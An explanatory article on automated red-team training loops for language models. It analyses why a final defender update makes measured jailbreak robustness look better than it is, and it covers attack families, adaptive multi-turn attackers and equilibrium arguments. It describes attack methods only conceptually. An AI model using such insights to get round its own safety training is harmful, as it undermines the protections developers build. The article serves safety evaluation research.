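# Iterative red-team training that ends with a defender update: effects on measured robustness, and corrections

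## How red-team training loops work and which side moves last

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures before someone else does. With a large language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, the attack is usually a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model give an answer its developers trained it to withhold, such as instructions for a crime. Developers respond with safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further on harmful requests paired with safe answers. This adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make safe answers more likely.

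For some years people wrote most of the attacks. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *MART* that Anthropic gathered 42,000 red-teaming prompts with over 100 crowdworkers for its early Claude training, and that more than 350 people attacked Meta's Llama 2-Chat over several months. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues trained one language model to attack another, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, credit that work with introducing the approach.

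In a red-team training loop, an attacker writes prompts meant to draw harmful output from the defender, the language model that the developers intend to release. The attacker may be a model, an algorithm or a person. The defender trains on the results, and then the attacker tries again.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which researchers calculate in two ways that are easy to confuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the share of harmful requests for which the defender produces a harmful answer. Other researchers count the share of attempts that produce one. The two rates differ widely when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, an attack that works on 10% of them would succeed on about 65% of requests within ten tries. In most of this work, another model judges which answers are harmful.

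### A round of MART

MART, short for multi-round automatic red-teaming, is an early and fairly simple loop. Ge and colleagues, most of them at Meta, started the attacker and the defender from the same model, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts by hand and kept roughly 1,700 for training. Before the first round, they trained the attacker on pairs of these prompts that shared a topic and a style, so that it could produce variations on a given prompt.

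1. The attacker writes new prompts, each a variation on a prompt that worked in the previous round.
2. The defender answers them.
3. Two reward models (networks trained to predict human ratings) score every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. Prompts whose answers scored badly on safety become training data for the attacker. Answers that scored well on both counts become training data for the defender, together with the prompts that drew them.
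5. Both models train on their share, and the next round begins.

The helpfulness score keeps the defender from learning to refuse everything. In one example, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was left out of the training set. An answer to a question about dodging taxes also scored 0.91 for safety, but it scored 0.85 for helpfulness and was included, because it explained that tax evasion is illegal and then described lawful ways to pay less.

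Because of this sorting, the defender trained mostly on attacks it had already handled well. In most rounds it gave one answer per prompt, so a prompt that beat it was added to the attacker's training data and contributed nothing to the defender's. Ge and colleagues made two exceptions. In the first round, they added answers that the defender gave with a safety instruction placed before the prompt. In the last, they sampled several answers per prompt, so a prompt that had succeeded once could still yield a safe answer.

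In round $t$, the attacker $A_t$ writes prompts $P_t$, and the defender $D_t$ answers them. $A_{t+1}$ is then trained on the prompts that beat $D_t$, and $D_{t+1}$ on the good answers of $D_t$. The finished defender, $D_T$, therefore learned from prompts put to its predecessor, $D_{T-1}$. The attacker that wrote those prompts was last updated on successes against an even earlier defender, $D_{T-2}$.

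The final round produces one more attacker, $A_T$, which has learned from the attacks that beat $D_{T-1}$. The algorithm then returns $A_T$ and the finished defender, $D_T$, and stops, so $A_T$ never writes prompts for another round and no attacker trains on $D_T$'s answers.

### What MART measured

Ge and colleagues tested the defender on three sets of prompts. The first was SafeEval, a fixed set of 752 of the handwritten prompts, held back from training. The second was Anthropic Harmless, a public set of 2,312 adversarial prompts from another source, and the third was the attacker's newly generated prompts. The violation rate is the share of answers that the safety reward model scored below 0.5. With one answer per prompt, this is the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

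| Prompts | Before MART | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval (fixed) | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic Harmless (fixed) | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| Newly generated attacks | no figure | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

The fall from 31.38% to 4.79% is the 84.7% reduction that Ge and colleagues report in their abstract. Human annotators who checked the same set found a smaller reduction, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Some of the difference may come from the judge, because the reward model that scored the test had also selected the training data. Ge and colleagues ran the human check because they had this concern themselves.

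The bottom row differs from the other two. Between iterations 1 and 2, the rate on SafeEval fell by a third while the rate on new attacks rose slightly. At iteration 4, new attacks still succeeded about twice as often as SafeEval prompts. The two sets differ in more than their age, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an adaptive attacker, but the results are what one would expect if the attacker kept up with the defender for part of the run.

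Ge and colleagues do not say whether an "iteration" column describes the defender before or after that round's update, so it is unclear which defender faced which prompts in the bottom row. The SafeEval figure for iteration 1 is half the starting figure, so it must have been measured after at least one safety update. The figures for generated attacks could have been measured before or after the update. Step 3 of the loop produces the failure rate of $D_t$ on $P_t$ as a by-product, and the first entry, 29.74%, is close to the untrained model's SafeEval score, which would fit a measurement taken before the update. If that is right, the 10.21% belongs to the finished defender's predecessor. If the measurement came after the update, the 10.21% belongs to the finished defender, facing either prompts it had just trained on or new ones from $A_T$.

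The ambiguity matters less here because, even on the most favourable reading, the attacker that produced the 10.21% figure was stale, meaning it had last adapted to an earlier version of the defender. MART reports no figure for a fresh attacker, one adapted to the finished defender with the defender's weights frozen.

Ge and colleagues stopped at iteration 4 because the violation rate on generated prompts was near 10%, which made it hard to collect enough training data for another round, and because they considered the safety level reasonable. They guessed that further gains would need red-teaming from outside the loop, by other jailbreaking methods or by people. They stopped, then, partly because the loop's own attacker rarely succeeded, which could mean that the defender was robust or that the attacker was no longer finding new kinds of attack.

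### Two meanings of moving first

In game theory, when one side of a contest commits to a strategy before the other, the side that commits first is called the leader. The other side, the follower, sees the leader's strategy and plays its best response, which is the strategy that does best against it. Whether the defender is the leader or the follower depends on which of two contests is being considered.

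The first takes place inside a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it with a pair of sampling rules, one for the attacker $\pi_A$ and one for the defender $\pi_D$. With $h_k$ for everything the two have exchanged before turn $k$, the rules shorten to

$$p_k \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid h_k, o, s), \qquad r_k \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid h_k, p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the attacker's prompt in turn $k$, $r_k$ is the defender's reply, $o$ is the harmful objective and $s$ is an instruction about which strategy to use. The attacker picks $p_k$ knowing the earlier replies. The defender picks $r_k$ knowing $p_k$ as well. Within a turn, then, the defender moves second, though with a handicap: $o$ appears on the attacker's side only, so the defender sees the request without the purpose behind it.

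The second contest runs across training and release. Here the defender's strategy is the whole rule $\pi_D$ that assigns replies to prompts, rather than a single reply. The developers fix that rule when they freeze the weights and release the model. The defender is the leader in this contest because attackers choose afterwards. They can query the released model and discard whatever fails, and the model keeps applying the same rule until the developers change it.

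Similarly, a chess program sees each of its opponent's moves before replying, but this doesn't protect it from an opponent who has studied a copy of it. The opponent can spend a month searching for a line that beats the program. If the program always plays the same way, it will lose to that line every time.

In a loop like MART, the defender moves last during training, because its final update adjusts it to attack prompts that already exist. After release the order reverses, and attackers can choose their prompts in response to the defender.

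Multi-turn attacks make the two contests easy to confuse, because the attacker adapts to the finished defender, but only within the conversation. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to hold dialogues of up to five turns and to reason about the defender's previous reply before writing the next prompt. In each of three iterations, the researchers generated dialogues between the current attacker and defender, then trained both models on them. Afterwards, they tested the final attacker against every version of the defender on 200 harmful requests.

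The final attacker succeeded on 74.5% of requests against the original Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its success rate fell to 42.5% against the defender after one iteration, 30.5% after two and 23.5% after three. With Llama2-7B-Chat as the defender, the rate fell from 50.5% to 24.0%. The final attacker received the third defender's replies during their dialogues, but its weights were last trained on dialogues with the second. It had therefore trained against the defender in the 30.5% result but not the one in the 23.5% result. Some of the drop between those results is presumably real improvement. Measuring how much comes from the attacker's outdated training would require a fourth attacker trained on the third defender, which Guo and colleagues do not report.

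The paper does test the final Zephyr defender against two multi-turn attack methods from outside the loop. ActorAttack succeeded on 12.5% of requests, down from 43.5% on the original model, and RedQueen on 19.5%, down from 57.5%. These results suggest that the defender learned something more general than how to resist the attacker it trained against, but they don't measure how well an attacker trained against that final defender would do. The paper's limitations section also describes its tests on two standard safety datasets as static and leaves a dynamic evaluation to future work.

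### Do loops really end with a defender update?

MART and MTSA effectively update the attacker and defender at the same time in each round, rather than strictly alternating with the defender last. Both algorithms list the attacker's update first, but both updates draw on the same round's data and neither uses the other's result, so swapping their order would change nothing.

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which three red-teaming methods attack the current model each round. An automated research agent then tries out training recipes on the successful attacks. A resulting model can replace the current one only if it is safer on a validation set and stays within a set tolerance of the original model on following instructions and on answering harmless requests. If several models pass, the safest becomes the next round's target. If none passes, the loop ends and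 the current model stays.

For all four models in the study, the loop ended after one to three accepted updates, with a final round of attacks that led to no change in the model's weights. The attackers may still have found new attacks in that round, because a round can also fail when every candidate loses too much helpfulness or when training on the new attacks brings no gain on the validation prompts.

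Zheng and colleagues also tested the four finished models with X-Teaming, an attack outside the training pool in which several agents adapt their prompts to the model's replies over a conversation. It succeeded on 16.98% to 43.40% of requests, depending on the model, compared with 64.78% to 100% before training. On WildJailbreak, the benchmark closest to the training data, the finished models failed on only 0.35% to 2.60% of prompts. Safin-1 had the lowest failure rate on WildJailbreak but the highest under X-Teaming. The benchmark alone would therefore give a very different impression of these models. However, X-Teaming is a different and harder kind of attack as well as an adaptive one, so the gap between the two scores can't be attributed entirely to adaptation.

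The comparison includes five other loops. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) introduced AdvGame, which trains two models at the same time. *MAGIC* (2026) freezes one side while the other trains. The other two are *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) and AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues).

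In the table's last column, an attack counts as fresh if the attacker revised its prompts against the finished defender over repeated tries or turns. Retraining the attacker's weights on the finished defender would be a more demanding test, and the column lists it separately.

| Loop | Side updated last | Did the finished defender meet a fresh attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| MART, Ge and colleagues | Neither: both train on the same round's prompts | Not reported |
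| Self-RedTeam, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* | Neither: one model trains in both roles | Tests include 14 safety benchmarks and "dynamic evaluations" |
| MTSA, Guo and colleagues | Neither: both train on the same round's dialogues | In part: multi-turn attackers that read its replies; retrained attacker not reported |
| AdvGame, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | Neither: both train concurrently | Tests include four standard benchmarks |
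| MAGIC, *MAGIC* | Alternates, one side at a time | Yes, in a replication by Zheng and colleagues: X-Teaming succeeded on 16.98% to 97.48% of requests across three models |
| CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues | Defender | Yes: PAIR, which rewrites its prompts after refusals; retrained attacker not reported |
| AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Alternates every 10 steps; last side not reported | Not reported; standard benchmarks only |
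| ReSI, Zheng and colleagues | Defender, followed by one more round of attacks | Yes: X-Teaming, 16.98% to 43.40% of requests |

Two of the eight loops, CHASE and ReSI, literally end with a defender update. In four others, neither side moves last. The remaining two alternate between attacker and defender updates, so which side moves last depends on where training stops.

A defender ends up ahead of its attacker whenever no attacker update follows the defender's final one, even if the defender doesn't literally move last. This includes simultaneous updates, where each side's last step responds to the other side as it was before that step. The attacker's lag can be as small as one optimisation step in a loop that updates both sides concurrently, but in MART it is a full round of fine-tuning. Among these loops, only an alternating one that happened to stop after the attacker's turn would avoid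 the lag. In AdvGRPO, that turn would give the attacker ten steps of training against the finished defender.

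## Why the last defender update makes robustness look better than it is

Let $L(d, a)$ be the success rate of attacker $a$ against defender $d$. It can count attempts or harmful requests, provided it counts the same thing throughout. In the last round of an alternating loop, the developers fit attacker $a_T$ to the current defender, $d_{T-1}$. They then freeze $a_T$ and train the final defender, $d_T$, to make $L(d, a_T)$ as small as possible. If that update fully succeeds,

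$$L(d_T, a_T) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a L(d, a) \;\le\; \max_a L(d_T, a).$$

The left-hand term is the in-loop score, the success rate of the last training attacker against the finished defender. The right-hand term is the worst-case score, the success rate of the best attacker within a stated budget against the same defender. The middle term is the lowest worst-case score that any defender could have.

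The first inequality holds because the best attacker against any defender $d$ does at least as well as $a_T$, which is one of the available attackers. So $L(d, a_T) \le \max_a L(d, a)$ for every $d$, and the minimum of the left side over all defenders can't exceed the minimum of the right side. The minimum of the left side is $L(d_T, a_T)$, because the developers trained $d_T$ to reach it. The second inequality holds because the middle term is a minimum over all defenders, including $d_T$, so the worst-case score of $d_T$ can't be lower.

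The in-loop attack success rate therefore understates how often fresh attackers would succeed against the released model, and it is usually too low for any other model as well. A team that reports 5% may be unable to train any defender that keeps fresh attackers to that rate.

The same inequality holds for any frozen attacker, because the proof never uses the fact that $a_T$ had adapted to $d_{T-1}$. Adaptation does affect the size of the gap, because an attacker fitted to one defender tends to concentrate on that defender's weak points, and the next defender can do very well by fixing just those.

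The middle term is what a defender would score if its developers had trained it to be the leader. In *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) explain that a leader should work out the follower's best response to each available action, then pick the action with the best outcome given that response. They note that security models often cast the defender as leader. When the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, a defender who leads solves $\min_d \max_a L(d, a)$.

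### A wrong number and a worse model

Write $V$ for the middle term. The measurement gap, which is the worst-case score minus the in-loop score, then splits into two parts:

$$\max_a L(d_T, a) - L(d_T, a_T) \;=\; \big[\max_a L(d_T, a) - V\big] \;+\; \big[V - L(d_T, a_T)\big].$$

The first bracket measures harm to the model, which is the extra success attackers have because the developers released $d_T$ rather than the defender that best withstands attacks after release. The second bracket measures only how far the reported number falls below the best achievable worst case. A defender scored against a weak attacker can have a large measurement gap and still be the best one available, in which case only the report needs correcting.

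When the final update is an exact best response, the measurement gap equals the duality gap from game theory for the pair $(d_T, a_T)$, which is the sum of what each side could gain by switching to its best response while the other stays put. The defender has nothing left to gain against $a_T$, so the whole gap is what a fresh attacker could gain against $d_T$. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) uses the duality gap to measure distance from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

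There is also a theoretical reason to expect the first bracket to be positive. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2026), Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues prove that when followers adapt to a leader, an update based only on their current play can make the leader worse off, because it ignores how the leader affects their responses. Training a defender (the leader) against a frozen attacker (the follower) is an update of that kind.

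### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the defender's last update is an exact best response, but real training only approximates one. *MAGIC*, for instance, pushes the defender towards a best response by rewarding the safer of several sampled answers. If the updated defender scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score against $a_T$, the in-loop score can exceed $V$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker's update doesn't need to be exact. Even with a poorly trained defender, the in-loop score can't exceed the worst-case score, as long as the worst-case budget allows the last training attacker and both scores use the same requests and judge.

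The other assumption is that the two sides have opposed payoffs. On harmful objectives, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to one minus the attacker's score for the same answer. But on benign objectives they reward the defender for helpfulness, which has no counterpart on the attacker's side. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds bonuses to the attacker's reward for correct formatting and for using neglected strategies. It calls the resulting game general-sum, meaning one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

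The minimum in the inequality has to range only over defenders that are useful enough to release. A defender that refuses everything would score 0% against every attacker, so including it would make the minimum zero and the inequality useless. The proof still works with this restriction, provided that $d_T$ is the safest of those defenders against $a_T$. Attackers with other aims, such as getting one particular dangerous answer, may not choose the attack with the highest overall success rate, but they matter less because the worst-case score still limits how often they can succeed.

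### Three families of attack

Suppose every attack belongs to one of three families, A, B and C, and attacks from each family succeed against an untrained defender 45% of the time. Devoting all the training effort to one family lowers its success rate to 5%, and devoting part of the effort lowers the rate proportionally. If $e_i$ is the share of effort devoted to family $i$, that family's success rate is $45 - 40e_i$ per cent, and the three shares add up to one.

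If the last attacker used attack family A, the defender's best response is to put all its training effort into A. Attacks in the loop then succeed 5% of the time, but an attacker who switches to B or C succeeds 45% of the time, the same as without training. If the defender instead divides its effort equally among the three families, each succeeds on 31.7% of attempts, so the in-loop and worst-case scores agree. No other division lowers the worst-case rate, because the three rates always average 31.7% and the highest can't be below the average.

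The fitted defender's in-loop score is 5%, but its true value is 45%, a measurement gap of 40 points. Of these, 13.3 points are harm to the model, since the lowest achievable value is 31.7%. The other 26.7 points are the difference between that value and the reported 5%. Selecting a defender by in-loop score would favor the fitted one, which is worse, because it scores 5% and the other scores 31.7%.

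A fixed attack set doesn't help here. On an even mix of the three families, the fitted defender scores $(5 + 45 + 45)/3 = 31.7\%$ and the equal-effort defender also scores 31.7%, because the mix measures the total amount of training but not how the developers spread it across them.

Yu and colleagues report something similar in real models. DACE alternates attacker and defender updates, rewards the attacker for covering a grid of 120 strategies, and retrains the defender on a stored pool of earlier successful attacks. The researchers also ran the loop once without the coverage reward and once without the stored pool. On WildJailbreak, a fixed benchmark, the two resulting defenders failed on nearly the same share of adversarial prompts, 15.0% without the coverage reward and 16.0% without the pool. But when the researchers replayed 4,000 attacks from around step 100 of each run against that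 run's final defender, 9.4% succeeded in the run without the coverage reward and 24.5% in the run without the pool. The size of this difference is uncertain because the two runs produced different attacks and each configuration was run only once.

### The loop goes round in circles

In the three-family example, more rounds don't improve the defender. Once the defender has put its effort into A, the attacker's best response is B or C. If the attacker picks B, the defender's best response is to move all its effort to B, which leaves A as exposed as it was at the start.

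| Round | Attacker uses | Success on A, B, C after the defender's update | In-loop score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5%, 45%, 45% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | B | 45%, 5%, 45% | 5% | 45% |
| 3 | C | 45%, 45%, 5% | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | A | 5%, 45%, 45% | 5% | 45% |
| Average of the defenders from rounds 1 to 3 | | 31.7%, 31.7%, 31.7% | | 31.7% |

Starting from the equal-effort defender wouldn't help. If the attacker uses A, moving a tenth of the total effort from B and C to A improves the in-loop score from 31.7% to 27.7% but worsens the worst-case score from 31.7% to 33.7%. The loop moves away from the best defender because every step in that direction improves the in-loop score.

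The average in the bottom row beats every defender in the cycle. Developers can obtain it by keeping all three defenders and picking one at random for each attempt, without letting the attacker know which. They can also build averaging into the training itself. The result depends on how the attacker breaks ties. After each defender update, two families are equally good for the attacker. An attacker that only alternated between A and B would produce defenders that average 25%, 25% and 45%, so the worst case would be 45%, no better than the last defender's. Breaking ties at random would even out the three families in the long run.

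Game theorists have long known that players' strategies can cycle forever while their average converges to an equilibrium. They call this time-average convergence, and they call it last-iterate convergence when the strategies themselves approach equilibrium. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) sets out this distinction. The textbook example is Matching Pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) explains that players who gradually shift towards whichever choice does better circle around the fifty-fifty equilibrium, while the average of their play converges to it. *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves a similar result for players who take turns making small gradient updates,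 and derives it from the cycling itself.

These theorems cover gradual learning, but each update in the example is a full best response. They also assume that the game stays the same. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that the average can settle away from equilibrium when the payoffs vary in a repeating pattern. Finally, the theorems are about averaging strategies, which is not the same as averaging the weights of several neural networks.

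The example is extreme because the defender forgets everything about A as soon as it trains on B. Language models seem to forget only partly. In DACE without the stored pool, attacks from around steps 100, 200 and 300 succeeded against the final defender 24.5%, 20.1% and 12.8% of the time. The defender was weakest against the oldest attacks, as one would expect if it was partly forgetting them. With the pool, the rates were 7.3%, 7.8% and 8.1%, so the oldest attacks no longer succeeded most often. Every one of these attacks had succeeded when it entered the pool, so even the defender trained without the pool had kept most of what it learned.

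Other loops show steadier progress. In *RvB* (2026), a "blue team" revises a guardrail, a defence that intercepts attacks, after each round. Later versions did better against attacks from every round, including the first. A guardrail that accumulates rules presumably has less need to drop old ones. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained attackers and defenders together, mostly on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the defender reads. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose more or less steadily. With few exceptions, later attackers were also better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender, whereas in a pure cycle the round 4 attacker would be no better than the round 1 attacker.

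That last finding is evidence against cycling, but not against the measurement gap. If attackers keep improving, each saved defender does worse against the next attacker than against the one it trained on, so the reported attack success rate can be too low even when both sides improve every round. Cycling and forgetting mainly affect whether the released model is worse than it could have been.

### How much protection carries over

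The example so far assumes that training on one family doesn't reduce attack success on the others. Suppose instead that half the benefit carries over, so that full effort on A lowers A by 40 points and B and C by 20 each. Attacks from A, B and C then succeed 5%, 25% and 25% of the time against the fitted defender, and 18.3% of the time each against the equal-effort defender. The measurement gap falls to 20 points, of which 6.7 are harm to the model. Both defenders average 18.3% on an even mix, so testing on one still wouldn't distinguish them.

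More generally, let $c$ be the fraction of the benefit that carries over. The fitted defender's worst-case score is $45 - 40c$ per cent, and its measurement gap is $40(1 - c)$ points. When $c = 1$, every division of effort gives 5 per cent on every family, so the gap disappears. The loop then doesn't cycle, and the score is the same whether the attacker or the defender is updated last.

The severity of the problem therefore depends largely on $c$, which probably has no single value for language models. Markasserithodi and colleagues found that $c$ depends on the training attacks. Their defender, trained on rewrites that an attacker had discovered by reinforcement learning, improved on average against five attack methods absent from its training. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise in this way. The first defender's average score on StrongREJECT,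 a 0-to-1 scale that combines refusal with how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, fell by 43.2%. The fall was only 20% to 28% against PAIR, the attack that rewrites prompts after refusals. Against translation into low-resource languages, the score on one benchmark rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which amounts to a negative $c$.

The DACE results suggest that protection weakens as attacks move away from the training data. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the defender and GPT-4o as judge, training cut the failure rate on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, which resemble the training attacks, from 65.6% to 25.7%. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that searches against the finished defender, fell from 75.0% of requests to 42.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, fell only from 94.9% to 79.1%. The tests differ in their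 requests and in how many tries they allow, so the three drops can't be converted into three values of $c$, but they make full carry-over hard to believe for this defender.

### Stopping when the attacker fails

Many teams stop a loop when its own attacker no longer succeeds, and Ge and colleagues describe MART this way. This stopping rule further inflates measured robustness, because it ends training at a moment when the attacker happens to be doing badly.

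In the three-family example without carry-over, an attacker that always finds its best response would never trigger such a rule, because it would always find a family with a 45% success rate. Now suppose that in each round it has a 10% chance of missing the open families and repeating its previous attack. The loop then has a 65% chance of stopping within ten rounds. Whenever it stops, the team sees a 5% success rate and releases a defender with a worst-case score of 45%. With full carry-over, the rule would also stop the loop at 5%, but the defender would be robust, so the team can't distinguish the two cases from the stopping signal. Sampling noise also makes robustness look better than it is, because a team that stops at the first low reading is more likely to stop on one that is low by chance.

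Attackers do get worse during these loops. Yu and colleagues tested saved versions of the MAGIC attacker on 600 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as judge. Between training steps 150 and 300, the attacker's success rate against the MAGIC defender fell from 7.67% to 3.83%, which could be mistaken for the defender becoming more robust. Over the same steps, its average success rate against four models it had never trained against fell from 43.88% to 14.33%. The untrained model used as a baseline attacker reached 33.46%. The MAGIC defender appears to be the same finished model in every test. If so, the whole fall to 3.83% came from the attacker.

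The same experiment allows a rare like-for-like measurement of the gap. Against the MAGIC defender, with the same requests and judge, MAGIC's own attacker at step 300 succeeded on 3.83% of requests, the untrained attacker on 10.50%, and DACE's final attacker on 16.33%. The measurement gap was therefore at least 12.5 points, even though none of these attackers had adapted to the finished defender from outside the loop. DACE's own defender has a smaller gap, with DACE's final attacker succeeding on 5.33% of requests and the untrained one on 10.33%. Because the untrained attacker succeeded about twice as often, the trained attacker's score can't be the worst case. The defender may well be strong, as Yu and colleagues infer from the matched attacker's low success rate. Some of the untrained attacker's successes may also reflect the judge, since GPT-4o marked 12.19% of this defender's answers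 as harmful on another set of requests with no attack.

Part of the deterioration may come from the way attackers learn. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava trained attackers whose only reward was success, and tracked how varied their attacks remained compared with those of the untrained model. After twelve iterations, an attacker facing a regularly updated defender had kept 89% of its original variety, while one facing a frozen defender had kept only 50%. So attackers can narrow even when the defender isn't improving, and an attacker that later fails may simply have specialised in attacks that the defender has just learned to refuse. Tava ran each condition once, so the difference between the two is tentative. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that an attacker that repeats similar attacks also gives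 the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from.

When training stops affects measured robustness even if the attacker keeps finding new strategies. Wallace and colleagues observed a repeating cycle: the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker's success rate dipped until it found another. A team that stopped during a dip would report its best robustness result just before the attacker found its next strategy.

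### Adding a last attacker update

An obvious correction is to update the attacker once more. The developers freeze $d_T$, fit a new attacker $a_{T+1}$ to it, and report $L(d_T, a_{T+1})$. If the new attacker is a best response, this score equals the worst-case score. In the three-family example without carry-over, the reported score rises from 5% to 45%.

The extra attacker update corrects the measured success rate and reveals the harm to the defender, but it doesn't change the defender's weights. B and C still succeed 45% of the time, and the 13.3-point gap between this defender and the equal-effort defender remains. If the developers then train the defender on the new attacks, B succeeds 5% of the time, and A and C each succeed 45% of the time. The new attacker is now stale, so its success rate against the new defender is 5% again.

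The correction also relies on the extra update producing a good attacker. An attacker that has already collapsed onto one style may find very little after a few more training steps. In Yu and colleagues' test of the MAGIC defender, replacing the loop's own attacker with an untrained one raised the measured attack success rate from 3.83% to 10.50%.

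## The view that training to equilibrium makes the order irrelevant

In the three-family example, the defender had a fixed amount of training effort, so protecting itself against A left it exposed to B and C. Proponents of training to equilibrium first argue that real defenders don't face this trade-off. A language model reads each prompt before it answers, and every prompt has a safe answer, even if it is only a refusal, so in principle a defender could answer all of them safely.

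Every attacker has a success rate of zero against such a defender, $d^*$, so $d^*$ is a best response to all of them. Developers who had $d^*$ could update it last, against any attacker, old or new, without making it less robust. The in-loop score, the worst-case score and the lowest achievable worst case would all be zero, so the inequality in the previous section would hold with equality throughout.

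But $d^*$ isn't the only best response to a stale attacker. Any defender that safely answers the prompts this attacker writes does equally well against that attacker, however badly it answers other prompts. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to expect training to arrive at $d^*$ rather than at one of the other best responses. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame each give a theoretical argument about where such training should end up.

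### What the theorems prove

The simplest theorem is in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A reward model gives each pair of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ a score $R(x, y)$ between −1 and 1. Unsafe answers score −1, bare refusals score 0, and other safe answers score 0 or more depending on their quality. The defender tries to maximise the average score, and the attacker tries to minimise it. The theorem is that at any Nash equilibrium (where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone), the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

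The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt $x_0$ unsafely. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would hold the defender's average score to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score is −1. But the defender could score zero against the equilibrium attacker by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

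This proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, in which case the proof only shows that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt that the defender refuses, which scores zero. On a second prompt, the defender would give an excellent safe answer (+1) two thirds of the time and a harmful one (−1) a third of the time, for an average of one third. Switching to the second prompt would raise the score, which the attacker is trying to lower. Improving the answers to that prompt would not help the defender, because the attacker never sends it. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet a user seeking a harmful answer could send the second prompt and get one on a third of attempts.

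*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. When one side moves after seeing the other's move, each possible first move opens a smaller game of its own, called a subgame. Here, every prompt opens one. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires each side to play optimally in every subgame, including those that never come up in play. For the defender, this means

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot \mid x) \in \arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot \mid x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R_D(x, y)\big] \quad \text{for every prompt } x,$$

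where $R_D$ is the defender's reward. *MAGIC* calls this a pointwise best response. A defender can reach the highest possible average on a prompt only by giving its top-scoring answers and no others. If at least one safe fallback, such as a refusal, scores zero or more, then the top-scoring answers do too. Every answer that the defender might sample is then safe, where "safe" means a score of at least zero. In the example above, the defender would have to drop the harmful answer, even though nobody sends that prompt.

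AdvGame's argument, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, bears most directly on the order of updates. AdvGame penalises each model for drifting from its starting point. The paper then analyses the defender as if it were a table with a separate row of answer probabilities for each prompt. With one such row, the best choice has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta},$$

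where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker's strategy appears nowhere in this formula. It affects how often each row comes into use, but not what the row should contain. The best table is therefore the same against every attacker, and because the penalty makes the best row unique, a stale attacker can't lead the defender to a different one as long as it sends every prompt sometimes. In the three-family example, this would mean that fixing A takes nothing away from B or C.

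The resulting defender isn't perfectly safe, however, because the penalty keeps it close to the original model. AdvGame uses $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one safe and one harmful, and the original model gives each half the time. If the judge picks the safe answer in 95% of comparisons, training to equilibrium makes the harmful one extremely rare. If the judge picks the safe answer only 55% of the time, the equilibrium defender still gives the harmful one about 12% of the time. An attack that confuses both the judge and the defender can therefore still work at equilibrium.

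### Getting to an equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, the attacker is already a best response to the finished defender, so the measurement gap is zero by definition, at least for the reward the attacker is maximising. The theorems therefore describe the case where the attacker isn't stale. They don't show that a stale attacker is harmless or that training reaches equilibrium.

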